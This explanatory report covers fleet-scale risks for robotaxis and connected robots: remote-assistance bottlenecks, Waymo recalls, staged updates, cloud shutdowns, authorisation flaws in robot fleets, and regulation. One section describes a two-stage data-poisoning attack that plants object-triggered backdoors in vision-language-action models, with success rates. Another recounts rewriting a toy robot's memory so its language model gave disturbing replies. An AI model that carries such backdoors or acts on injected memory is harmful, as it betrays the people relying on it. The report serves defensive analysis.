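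An operator can also reduce $N$, the number of cars on the road. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. In San Francisco, Waymo let passengers finish their trips before it withdrew its cars, which was reasonable for the passengers but meant that the number of cars fell slowly. Stopping new rides is easier before the assistants are fully occupied.

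Sorting requests by urgency can change who waits, but it does not change the shortest possible average wait unless it also saves assistants time. A car in front of a fire engine should come before one in a parking bay, and a car at the head of a blocked line should come before those behind it. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that uses short messages from vehicles to identify which vehicles are likely to need an operator's attention. The software also gives the operator a quick explanation of the situation, which could shorten $S$.

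Some help could come from people already at the intersection. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Tandon and colleagues recommend cars that can recognise an officer's authority and follow gestures or spoken instructions. An officer could then wave through a whole line of robotaxis without calling anyone. The cars would also have to reject gestures from people without that authority.

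### When a car should go without asking

The remaining remedy is to let cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without waiting for a remote human to confirm. In December 2025, Waymo announced updates that would let its cars do so "more decisively". Waymo introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment and says the rule worked during smaller outages.

Cars have good reason to ask first, because waiting unnecessarily usually just delays other people, while entering a junction by mistake may injure someone. The software may also have misread the scene, for example because a lorry hides a working signal. Cars with the same software could repeat that mistake at many junctions, and a person looking at the video may catch it. The check adds little delay when an answer arrives within seconds.

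Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, gives preliminary findings on one case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one did not.

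Asking first also becomes harder to justify as the queue grows. A ten-second wait at a dark junction is usually harmless, but a ten-minute wait may block an ambulance. A car therefore needs a rule for unanswered requests as well as for lost connections. Waymo's cars are designed to pull over somewhere safe if they cannot keep a stable connection. Waymo says that in the blackout, requests still reached the assistants, and cars waited at junctions because nobody had answered yet.

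Aurora requires a truck to remain safe if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Brettin and colleagues similarly propose that remotely operated vehicles should operate only where they can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition by themselves. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, a car following this principle would first make sure it has somewhere to go if the answer is late. For example, it could ask before it reaches the stop line and turn into a side street after 30 seconds without a reply. If it has nowhere to go, treating the signal as a four-way stop may be safer than waiting in the junction, provided the car can see the crossing traffic clearly.

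### The July 2026 stranding

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again after the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that cars apparently ran out of battery in heavy traffic and stopped in the road. Witnesses saw some stopped for as long as 20 minutes. Waymo employees and local authorities, particularly the fire department, needed several hours to get into the jam and remove the cars.

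Trock relies on news reports and social media posts and does not mention a surge in requests or slow answers from assistants. On this evidence, the problem was empty batteries rather than overloaded assistants. An assistant's confirmation can release a car waiting for permission, but not one with an empty battery. More assistants or a marked blackout region would not have helped, but sending cars to charge before the fireworks ended might have.

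The July stranding resembles the blackout in one respect, because the cars needed help from a limited number of people at the same time. Physical recovery is also much slower than answering a question. If 60 cars had empty batteries and ten crews needed half an hour per car, clearing them all would take three hours, even without traffic delays.

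## Shared software defects, updates and withdrawn services

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its driving software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A better connection would not have removed this defect, which was present in all 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive on freeways without a human.

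### Why copies make the same mistake

Two robots that run the same model and see the same scene will usually do the same thing. Their behaviour varies a little, because their cameras are in slightly different positions and some models start from random numbers. But if training has left the model unable to recognise a certain arrangement of cones, both robots will usually fail to recognise it despite these differences.

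Suppose 100 cars each pass 100 road closures, and 1% of these passes end with a car in a closed lane. If the cars have human drivers who err independently, about one car enters the closed lane at each closure. If the cars run identical software, all 100 might handle 99 closures correctly and enter the closed lane at the hundredth. Testers who leave out that closure would miss the defect. Once someone finds it, the operator can keep every car away from that closure, which would not work for human errors because they are scattered across all the closures.

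A defect can also come from two pieces of software that each work as intended. Waymo's software has a feature that stops its cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature became a problem only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. All 3,067 of Waymo's driverless cars were affected.

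### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice that its vehicles have a safety defect, and a plan to fix it. The vehicles do not have to return to a workshop. Waymo owns all its cars and can remotely change their software or restrict where they drive.

| Recall filing | Defect | Cars | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Car drives on before a school bus has retracted its stop arm | 3,067 | Update on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
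| May 2026 | Car may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | 3,791 | Limits by weather and place; final fix still in development at the time of filing |
| July 2026 | Car may enter a freeway construction zone at speed | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then an update on all cars by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | 4,488 | No freeway driving; fix still in development |
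| November 2026 | Car may not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | 4,488 | Update completed on 6 November |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (May 2025) covers 1,212 cars. Eighteen months later, one defect affected 3.7 times as many. If each car meets difficult situations as often as before, weekly incidents grow by the same factor, even though no car has become more dangerous.

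The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day. It changed the cars' maps and added weather rules to keep the cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding.

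### Construction zones and the California freeway ban

Waymo cars had entered construction zones before the seven did in May. Waymo's recall filing of 2 July lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. After the Bay Area incident, it imposed restrictions again and developed an update that was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

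Freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, according to the filing. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July, so the cars may have driven without passengers at first.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

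California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department noted that the incidents had continued despite the earlier restriction and corrections. The ban covers tests as well as passenger rides and stays in force until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

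Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. Those rides had been available in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Critics could object that this was too much for 11 incidents without a collision or an injury. Waymo also says that its technology causes far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who switch to ordinary taxis will be less safe. But an average over all driving is weak evidence of the risk in closed lanes, where people work on foot and expect no traffic. A regulator can suspend one careless driver's licence and leave other drivers alone, but every Waymo car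 on the freeway had the same defect, so there was no safer group to exempt.

The ban also didn't cover surface streets, where Waymo's cars kept making more than half a million trips a week. An operator whose cars are all alike can't pull only the unsafe ones from service, but it can restrict the fleet to roads the cars handle well.

### One correction for every car

Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus defect in October 2025, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The first cars received it on 5 November and the last on 17 November. By contrast, many repairs to privately owned cars require a workshop visit that some owners never make. Waymo finished its update on how cars respond to officers directing traffic 13 days before it filed the recall. That defect had come to light after a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo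 Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer.

A software update can reach every car in a fleet without fixing the defect. Austin's school district reported five more school-bus incidents in November 2025 after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars might still have been waiting for the update, but later incidents continued after the rollout. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026, and most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified took place after the update was supposedly complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

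The inquiry has not yet established that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. Later incidents may also have other causes. In the January 2026 Austin case, for example, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals.

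Restrictions are more dependable than corrections because they don't require engineers to understand the defect. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, whatever is wrong with its software. But restrictions also reduce service, so the operator has a strong reason to lift them as soon as a correction looks good enough.

### How a careful update proceeds

Engineers first run the new version in simulation. They replay recordings from the fleet, including past incidents, and compare its decisions with the old version's. This should show whether a correction works in the cases that prompted it and whether it has changed anything else. The school-bus defect shows why the second check matters, since a change to one part of the software altered the effect of a feature in another. But simulation covers only situations that someone has recorded or imagined.

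Next, a small trial group of robots uses the new version, ideally with people watching. The group should be spread across different sites, because 100 robots in one warehouse all see the same shelves. Some robots should keep the old version for comparison. If incidents rise in both groups, the cause may be the weather or new packaging rather than the update.

The operator then extends the release in stages, for example to 1%, 10% and 50% of the fleet, and waits at each stage. A robot should switch versions only while it is parked or between tasks. According to its filing, Waymo released the school-bus correction gradually in this way after validating it. When the old version is dangerous, a slow release prolongs the risk. On 14 November, nine days into the release, Waymo received the last of the 12 citations it linked to the defect.

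The last safeguard is rollback, an automatic return to the old version. In a common design, the robot has two storage areas and installs the new version in the unused one, leaving the old version intact. After the restart, a small program checks that the cameras, motors and network work. If the new version doesn't pass within a few minutes, the robot restarts with the old one. The checking program has to run on the robot, since a bad update may have broken the network connection.

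Such a check catches software crashes but not bad decisions, because a car that drives into a construction zone may have working cameras, motors and brakes. To catch bad decisions, the management service has to compare incident rates between versions and stop the release if the new version's rate is higher. Rolling back an update also restores the old version's defects. Waymo could have removed the school-bus fault by returning to the software from before August 2025, but it would have lost every improvement made since.

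### How long a trial has to run

Suppose a new version causes a dangerous fault once in 10,000 robot-hours on average, and the faults occur independently. The chance of seeing at least one in $T$ hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-T/10{,}000}$$

For a 95% chance, $e^{-T/10{,}000}$ must equal 0.05, so $T$ = 10,000 × 3.0, or about 30,000 robot-hours. For a fleet of 4,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day, this means:

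| Share of fleet with the new version | Robots | Time to reach 30,000 hours | Average faults per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 37.5 days | 0.08 |
| 10% | 400 | 3.75 days | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 18 hours | 4 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 9 hours | 8 |

Engineers would find the fault fastest by releasing the update to the whole fleet at once. But if they need a day to notice it and stop the release, it will cause about eight more failures in the meantime, compared with fewer than one if only 10% of the fleet has the update.

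The 30,000 hours are a minimum. If monitoring detects only half of all faults, the trial needs 60,000. An increase in a known fault is even harder to detect. If the old version already fails once in 10,000 hours and the new one fails twice as often, 30,000 hours produce six faults on average instead of three. But the old version would also produce six or more in about 8% of such trials, so six faults would not prove that the new version is worse.

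Waymo's August 2025 release did not reach most of the fleet until mid-September, and the first known school-bus event came on 22 September. A rough calculation suggests that the earlier weeks of partial rollout might have revealed nothing because such events were rare. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, when about 3,067 cars were in use, which is about one citation per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a trial with 100 cars would need 390 days for a 95% chance of seeing one. Citations miss many events, but even if the true number was ten times higher, the trial would need 39 days during term, when school buses are running.

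### An update that stopped moving cars

In October 2025, the carmaker Stellantis sent an over-the-air update to some of its plug-in hybrid Jeeps. Owners then reported that their cars lost power while moving, in some cases on a highway (Ars Technica, *Software update bricks some Jeep 4xe hybrids over the weekend*, 2025). Stellantis withdrew the update, but that could not help drivers who had already installed it.

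These cars had human drivers, who could at least try to steer to the side of the road. The fault did not appear immediately after installation, so a check that ran only at the restart could have missed it. The rollback program would have to keep checking for faults during the first hours of driving, and even then it could not safely restart the car's software at speed. Withdrawing an update protects the vehicles that have not installed it yet, which is the main reason for releasing updates in stages.

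### Home robots whose makers switched off the servers

A robot with no software defect can still stop working if its maker closes the cloud service it depends on. Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800, relied on cloud models for its conversations. In December 2024 its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing after an investment fell through. It warned owners that the robots would stop working, although the motors, screen and microphones were still fine.

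Embodied offered an update that let a Moxie connect to a server of the owner's choice, but a robot had to receive it before Embodied's own servers went offline. Former staff published OpenMoxie, free software that turns a home computer into such a server. OpenMoxie replaced the bankrupt company's servers, but its original version still sent conversations to OpenAI's models, for which the owner needed an account, so the robot still depended on the cloud.

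Vorwerk, the German parent company of the robot vacuum maker Neato, closed the business in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years. In the autumn of 2025, it told customers that the service would end early. The robots can still clean when someone presses the button, because navigation and motor control run on board. But owners can no longer use the app to start the robot remotely, set schedules or mark areas it should avoid.

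The two products differ because of how their makers divided the work between robot and cloud years earlier. A maker that wants its robots to outlast the company can keep the basic functions on board and let owners choose another server. It should release the software that allows this while the business is healthy, because a company that runs out of money may have only days to write and test it.

### When a provider or government withdraws a model

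A robot maker can also lose access to another company's model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. There is no documented case of a robot stopping because of the withdrawal.

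General-purpose models like these would more plausibly plan a robot's tasks than control its motors. A robot that relied on one for planning could have finished its current step but not planned the next one. Backup servers in other regions would not have helped, because a withdrawal applies to every copy the provider runs. The robot maker would need a model from another provider, or one that it stores and runs on its own computers.

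Switching to another model in a hurry is in effect an untested update to every robot in the fleet at once. The new model may divide a task into different steps or misunderstand instructions that the old one handled well. A maker with 100 robots working 20 hours a day would need 15 days to run a 30,000-hour trial. If it had started on the day Anthropic's models were withdrawn, it would have finished four days before they came back. A maker that had already tested a second model could have switched on the day of the withdrawal.

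## How attackers can reach many robots through one service

In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. According to Fortune (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then logged in with the token that identified him as its owner. The servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 Romos in 24 countries, and he could watch through their cameras and listen through their microphones.

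A faulty update harms robots by accident, whereas an attacker with this kind of access could choose the moment, the robots and the commands.

### Where attackers can get in

| Point of entry | What an attacker gains | Robots exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's account | Whatever that user may see and order | One customer's robots, or all of them for an administrator |
| Management service | Tasks, settings and stored data | Every robot it manages |
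| Message server | Reports and camera images, sometimes commands | Every robot connected to it |
| Update signing key | Lasting control of the robots' software | Every robot that accepts the key |
| Shared model | Influence over how the robots move | Every robot that downloads the altered copy |
| Training data | A chance to plant a hidden behaviour | Every robot that runs the next model |

A message server passes messages between robots, apps and the management service. Each robot sends its reports on its own channels, and a program receives messages from the channels it subscribes to.

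To protect the robots' software, the maker digitally signs each update with a secret key, and the robots check the signature before they install it. Someone who steals the key can sign other software that the robots will then install. That software may stay on the robots after the maker changes the key, so this is probably the hardest kind of break-in to clean up. A robot that checks the signature on its programs but not on its model would also accept an altered model.

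None of the cases below involved a stolen signing key. Most of them came from a simpler mistake.

### Services that did not check who owned the robot

Before carrying out a command, a service has to check who is asking (authentication) and whether that person may give this command to this robot (authorisation). If it checks only who is asking, any customer's login works on every customer's robots.

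On 12 August 2025, a security researcher found this mistake in the management service of Pudu, a Chinese company whose robots carry food in restaurants and medicine in hospitals. Anyone with a valid login could send any robot anywhere, change its settings or read its call history (BobDaHacker, 2025, *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company*). Briefly's *Chinese Pudu robots found open to hijacking*, a news summary, puts the fleet at over 100,000 robots.

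BobDaHacker first accused Pudu of ignoring several reports until the researcher wrote to two large restaurant chains, but withdrew the accusation on 3 September after a meeting with the company. Pudu had not received the first emails, and it began a repair once it saw the report. It fixed the flaw by 29 August, at most 17 days after the discovery, but the lack of a working address for security reports delayed the fix.

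According to DroneXL (2026), DJI's message server mistakenly let any logged-in user subscribe to the channels of every robot, and Azdoufal's program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. DJI pointed out that it encrypts the connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server, but Azdoufal was a logged-in customer, so the server sent him the messages.

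DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company discovered the flaw itself in late January and reports no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. DJI released automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers, and thousands of robots were still sending Azdoufal their reports after a spokesperson said the flaw was fixed. On 17 February, a customer could still view a Romo's camera stream without its PIN, and DJI was working on another flaw that The Verge had agreed not to describe. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that DJI apparently paid Azdoufal $30,000.

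The largest case involved Shark vacuums from the American company SharkNinja. Each robot proves its identity to the cloud with a digital certificate. A researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from one vacuum and used it to run commands on a second. CyberInsider reports that tokay0 then monitored one region of Amazon's cloud for 24 hours and counted about 1.5 million Shark devices, of which at least 673,816 appeared vulnerable. The vulnerable count is an estimate based on how the devices responded, because tokay0 took control only of his own vacuums. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks on customers.

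SharkNinja had known about the problem since March 2026. Tokay0 published it on 13 July, and the company fixed it on 20 July, according to *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026). Another Shark vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, so SharkNinja may have introduced the flaw later, when it changed how it set up new robots.

In October 2026, Azdoufal showed that an intruder can also change what a robot tells its owner. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a talking toy robot whose maker had exposed 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. With a reporter's consent, Azdoufal rewrote the memory of the reporter's robot and altered its language model's replies. The robot then said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. It still warned against getting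 into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. Azdoufal demonstrated the attack on one robot, but said an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 at once.

### Attacks that need to start nearby

Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, has had flaws of both kinds. In 2025, researchers found that it had installed an undocumented remote-access program on every Go1 robot dog. According to ZME Science, outsiders could use it to view the cameras, locate the robots and take control of them. Andreas Makris, one of the researchers, told Axios it was unclear whether Unitree had intended the access for surveillance or had just programmed carelessly. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the backdoor intentional, but the researchers' findings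 don't settle whether it was.

Makris and Kevin Finisterre later found a Bluetooth flaw that gave anyone near certain Unitree robots full control of them. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* quotes Makris's warning that an infected robot could spread the attack to others in range. Unitree publicly thanked its critics and promised improvements. According to PC Gamer, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of a robot security company, told reporters that Unitree had ignored earlier reports.

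In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, notes that both require the attacker to be close by. One also exploited a flaw in a Unitree cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking that they owned the robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree added an ownership check in July. Unitree released new robot software on 1 September, but Laflamme has not tested whether it works.

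An attacker who has to stand near each robot can do less harm than one who can reach all of them from another country. But fleets are often kept in one building overnight, so an attack that spreads by Bluetooth could pass from one infected humanoid to every other humanoid in a charging room. Laflamme has tested this kind of spread only between two robots in the same room.

Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, has flaws that could let an attacker who joins the robot's own Wi-Fi network steer it, send its emergency stop command and lock out its operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE listed no fix for them.

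A database launched on 2 December 2026 gives some idea of how common such problems are. Of its 255 records specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login. This number doesn't show how many flaws expose a whole fleet, because an attack over a single robot's own Wi-Fi also counts as a network attack. Only 127 of the 255 records had a confirmed fix.

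### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker who can't break into the management service may still be able to influence the robots' shared model through data poisoning, which means adding misleading examples to its training data. This can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the backdoor because the model works normally without the trigger.

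*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) studies a trigger word in the instructions given to a real robot. It notes that a single malicious contributor can add recordings to a shared open-source dataset. *FlowHijack* (2026) argues that objects make better triggers, since an attacker can't easily slip a word into someone else's instruction. Its triggers include ordinary details such as an inverted cup or an open drawer.

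In November 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried to make vision-language-action models (VLAs) carry out a different task from the one in the instruction. In their poisoned demonstrations, an extra object appears on the table, and the robot arm puts that object on a plate, whatever the instruction asks for. These demonstrations made up 1% of the training data. The attack had two stages:

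1. With the original model unchanged, the researchers adjusted the object's surface pattern, size and position until the model paid more attention to it and less to the object in the instruction.
2. They then trained two small add-ons to the model, one on normal demonstrations and one on poisoned ones. This kept the many normal examples from drowning out the few poisoned ones. Finally, they merged both add-ons into the model.

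The researchers tested four VLAs in simulation, with 500 attempts with the trigger and 500 without it for each model and group of tasks. They also tested one model on a real robot arm, with 80 attempts with the trigger and 80 without it.

| Test | Normal success before the attack | Normal success after it | Attacker's task completed, with trigger | Instructed task failed, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
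| OpenVLA-OFT, one group of simulated tasks | 97.6% | 95.2% | 86.4% | 96.2% |
| Average of four models in simulation | 91.2% | 87.4% | 78.2% | 93.4% |
| Real arm, four tasks | 62.5% | 60.0% | 57.5% | 90.0% |

On the real arm, normal success fell from 50 of 80 attempts to 48, too small a drop for any tester to notice. For each task, the team mixed two poisoned demonstrations with 200 normal ones. The "before" figures for the simulations come from other publications, whose test conditions may have differed.

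Further training on clean data removed little of the backdoor. After 5,000 extra steps, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of attempts when the trigger was present, and its normal success rate had dropped to 90.2%.

### How far this is from a deployed fleet

Huang and colleagues had full access to the model and controlled its training. Someone who can only upload recordings has much less influence. In the first row's tests, the attack's success rate was 20.4% instead of 86.4% when the researchers did not adjust the object, even with their special training. An older method, which used ordinary training and a fixed object, reached only 7.6%. But making robots fail on cue is much easier than making them do something specific, since robots attacked with the older method still failed the instructed task in 93.6% of attempts with the trigger.

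One compromised robot could supply enough data to poison the model. Each of the 96 phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* contributed about 1% of the day's recordings on average, the same share that Huang and colleagues poisoned. However, an operator marked every attempt as a success or failure, and the model imitated only the successes. A robot that packed a strange object instead of the phone would have received a failing mark, unless the attacker could also change the marks.

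The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of a robot later. Someone would have to carry a specially patterned object to each site, so the attack would have the same limits as one made from nearby. A common trigger, such as an open drawer, would not require a visit, but it could activate the backdoor in robots everywhere, including during the maker's own tests, and so reveal it.

Huang and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar surroundings, and their real-world evidence comes from one robot arm. On this evidence, poisoning a fleet is possible but would take more skill and access than exploiting the login mistakes at Pudu and DJI.

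### What each defence limits

| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for each robot | A stolen credential identifies one robot, and the operator can cancel it | Broad permissions still let that robot reach others |
| Least privilege | Each user, robot and program can do only what its job requires | Accounts that need wide powers |
| Signed updates and models | Only the key's holder can supply software | A stolen key, or a poisoned model that the maker signs unknowingly |
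| Division into regions | One break-in reaches one region | Flaws that exist in every region |
| Speed and force limits on board | The harm a robot can do, whoever commands it | Spying, and a fleet that stands still |

Giving each robot its own certificate helps little unless the certificate's permissions are also limited. Shark's robots had separate certificates, but these carried permissions for other customers' robots, so stealing one was as bad as stealing a shared password. With least privilege, a vacuum's certificate would work only for that vacuum's channels.

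Dividing the cloud service into regions limited the damage an attacker could do in the Shark case. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) reports that the certificate worked only on robots in the same region. That region still contained about 1.5 million devices, and an attacker could have bought a vacuum in each of the other regions to reach the robots there. Smaller divisions, such as one per customer or warehouse, would contain a break-in better but give the operator more systems to maintain.

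On-board limits are the last defence if all the others fail. The energy of a moving robot grows with the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

A 100-kilogram delivery robot has 72 joules of kinetic energy at 1.2 metres a second but only 4.5 at 0.3. If its motor controller limits it to 0.3 metres a second near people, an intruder can still send it to the wrong room but can't ram anyone at full speed. The limit has to be in a separate controller that accepts no changes over the network. Laflamme gained control of the computer that runs the G1's movement, and an intruder who did the same could remove any limit it enforces.

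Poisoned data needs its own checks. An operator can record which robot and which person supplied each demonstration, so that engineers can remove everything from a suspicious source and retrain the model. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) proposes a check that runs while the robot is working. Its software finds parts of the camera image that draw the model's attention but are irrelevant to the task, and covers them before the image reaches the model. This could hide a trigger such as a strange cup beside the robot's work, but it would probably do less against a trigger that is part of the task, such as a drawer the robot has to close.

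### Whether a central service repairs flaws faster

Pudu, DJI and SharkNinja repaired their flaws without asking owners to do anything, which is an argument for central services. In September 2026, by contrast, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised owners of two Eufy robot vacuum models to install version 1.6.4 or later. On 27 October it corrected this to 1.4.6 or later for one model and 3.1.36 for the other, according to 日本時事新聞's *ロボット掃除機「Eufy」2機種に欠陥 米CISAが修正版の番号を訂正* (2026). Until the correction, an owner of the second model could have followed the advice exactly and still had a vulnerable robot.

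Repairs that owners must install also take time to spread. If half of the remaining owners install a repair each month, the average robot stays vulnerable for about 43 days (30 / ln 2) after the repair is released, and an eighth of the robots still are after three months. A change on a central server can protect every robot within hours.

But the maker has to act first, and SharkNinja took at least 111 days from the report to the repair. In that time, owners could do little except disconnect their vacuums. A fast repair also doesn't help against an attacker who finds the flaw before anyone else. Azdoufal collected his 100,000 messages in nine minutes, so someone with worse intentions could have finished long before DJI's first patch.

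A central operator could notice an attack sooner than thousands of separate owners could, because a single login receiving messages from 7,000 robots is easy to spot if the operator monitors for it. But SharkNinja's service allowed tokay0 to receive more than 10.5 million messages in a day.

Central repair therefore makes good sense once a flaw is known, especially for owners who would never install an update themselves. But that doesn't justify letting one login reach the whole fleet, because a maker can repair all its robots centrally and still limit each customer's account to that customer's robots.

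### European security duties

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most products that connect to a network, including robots. It also covers a maker's cloud service if the product needs that service for one of its functions, so a maker can break the law by leaving out an ownership check on its server, even if the robot itself is secure.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
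| 11 September 2026 | Makers must report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation applies |
| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply |

The reporting duty also covers robots that were already on the market. A maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty applies only when someone has used a flaw maliciously, so a report from a researcher like tokay0 would not trigger it.

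From December 2027, makers may not put a new product with known exploitable flaws on the market. They must protect it against unauthorised access, publish a contact for security reports and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The most serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

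A security inspection can miss flaws in the cloud service if it covers only the robot. DJI lists a certificate for the Romo under EN 18031, a European security standard for radio equipment. Testing the robot alone could not have revealed that DJI's message server gave one customer access to everyone else's channels.

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, requires a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. A connection to a remote device must not make the machine dangerous. The machine must also record evidence of changes, authorised or not, to software that its safety depends on. These rules apply to warehouse robots and industrial arms, but not to household appliances such as robot vacuums.

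Robotaxis come under separate European vehicle rules, which have their own cybersecurity requirements. Robots made solely for military use are outside both regulations.

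## Who can command, stop and inspect a fleet

A fleet's operator can use a management service to see where every robot is, give it new orders and replace its software. This access helps the operator catch and correct faults, but it also puts many machines under the direct control of a few people. An attacker who breaks into the service gains the same access.

### The case for central control

A central operator notices rare faults much sooner than separate owners. If a fault appears eight times a day across a fleet of 4,000 robots, the operator can compare the recordings. The owner of one robot sees the fault about once every 16 months and may take it for bad luck.

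The operator can also respond across the whole fleet at once. After one empty Waymo car drove into deep water, the company restricted all its cars the same day. If the cars had belonged to thousands of separate owners, each owner would have had to hear of the danger and act on it.

Regulators benefit too, because they deal with only one company. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the department limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Such limits would be hard to enforce against thousands of owners who each chose their own software.

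### The case against

One person with the right account might be able to order 4,000 robotaxis to block a city's bridges, and no driver would have to agree. A taxi company could not quietly give 4,000 human drivers the same order, because many would refuse and some would call the police.

A harmful order to the whole fleet could come from an executive, an employee acting against the company's wishes or a thief with stolen credentials. A government could also compel the company to send one. A faulty model can cause similar harm without anyone intending it, because a planning mistake in the management service can send every robot to the wrong place.

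The people who command a fleet usually also keep its records. An administrator who misuses the fleet may be able to delete the evidence, so central logging helps outsiders only if they can get the logs and check that nothing is missing.

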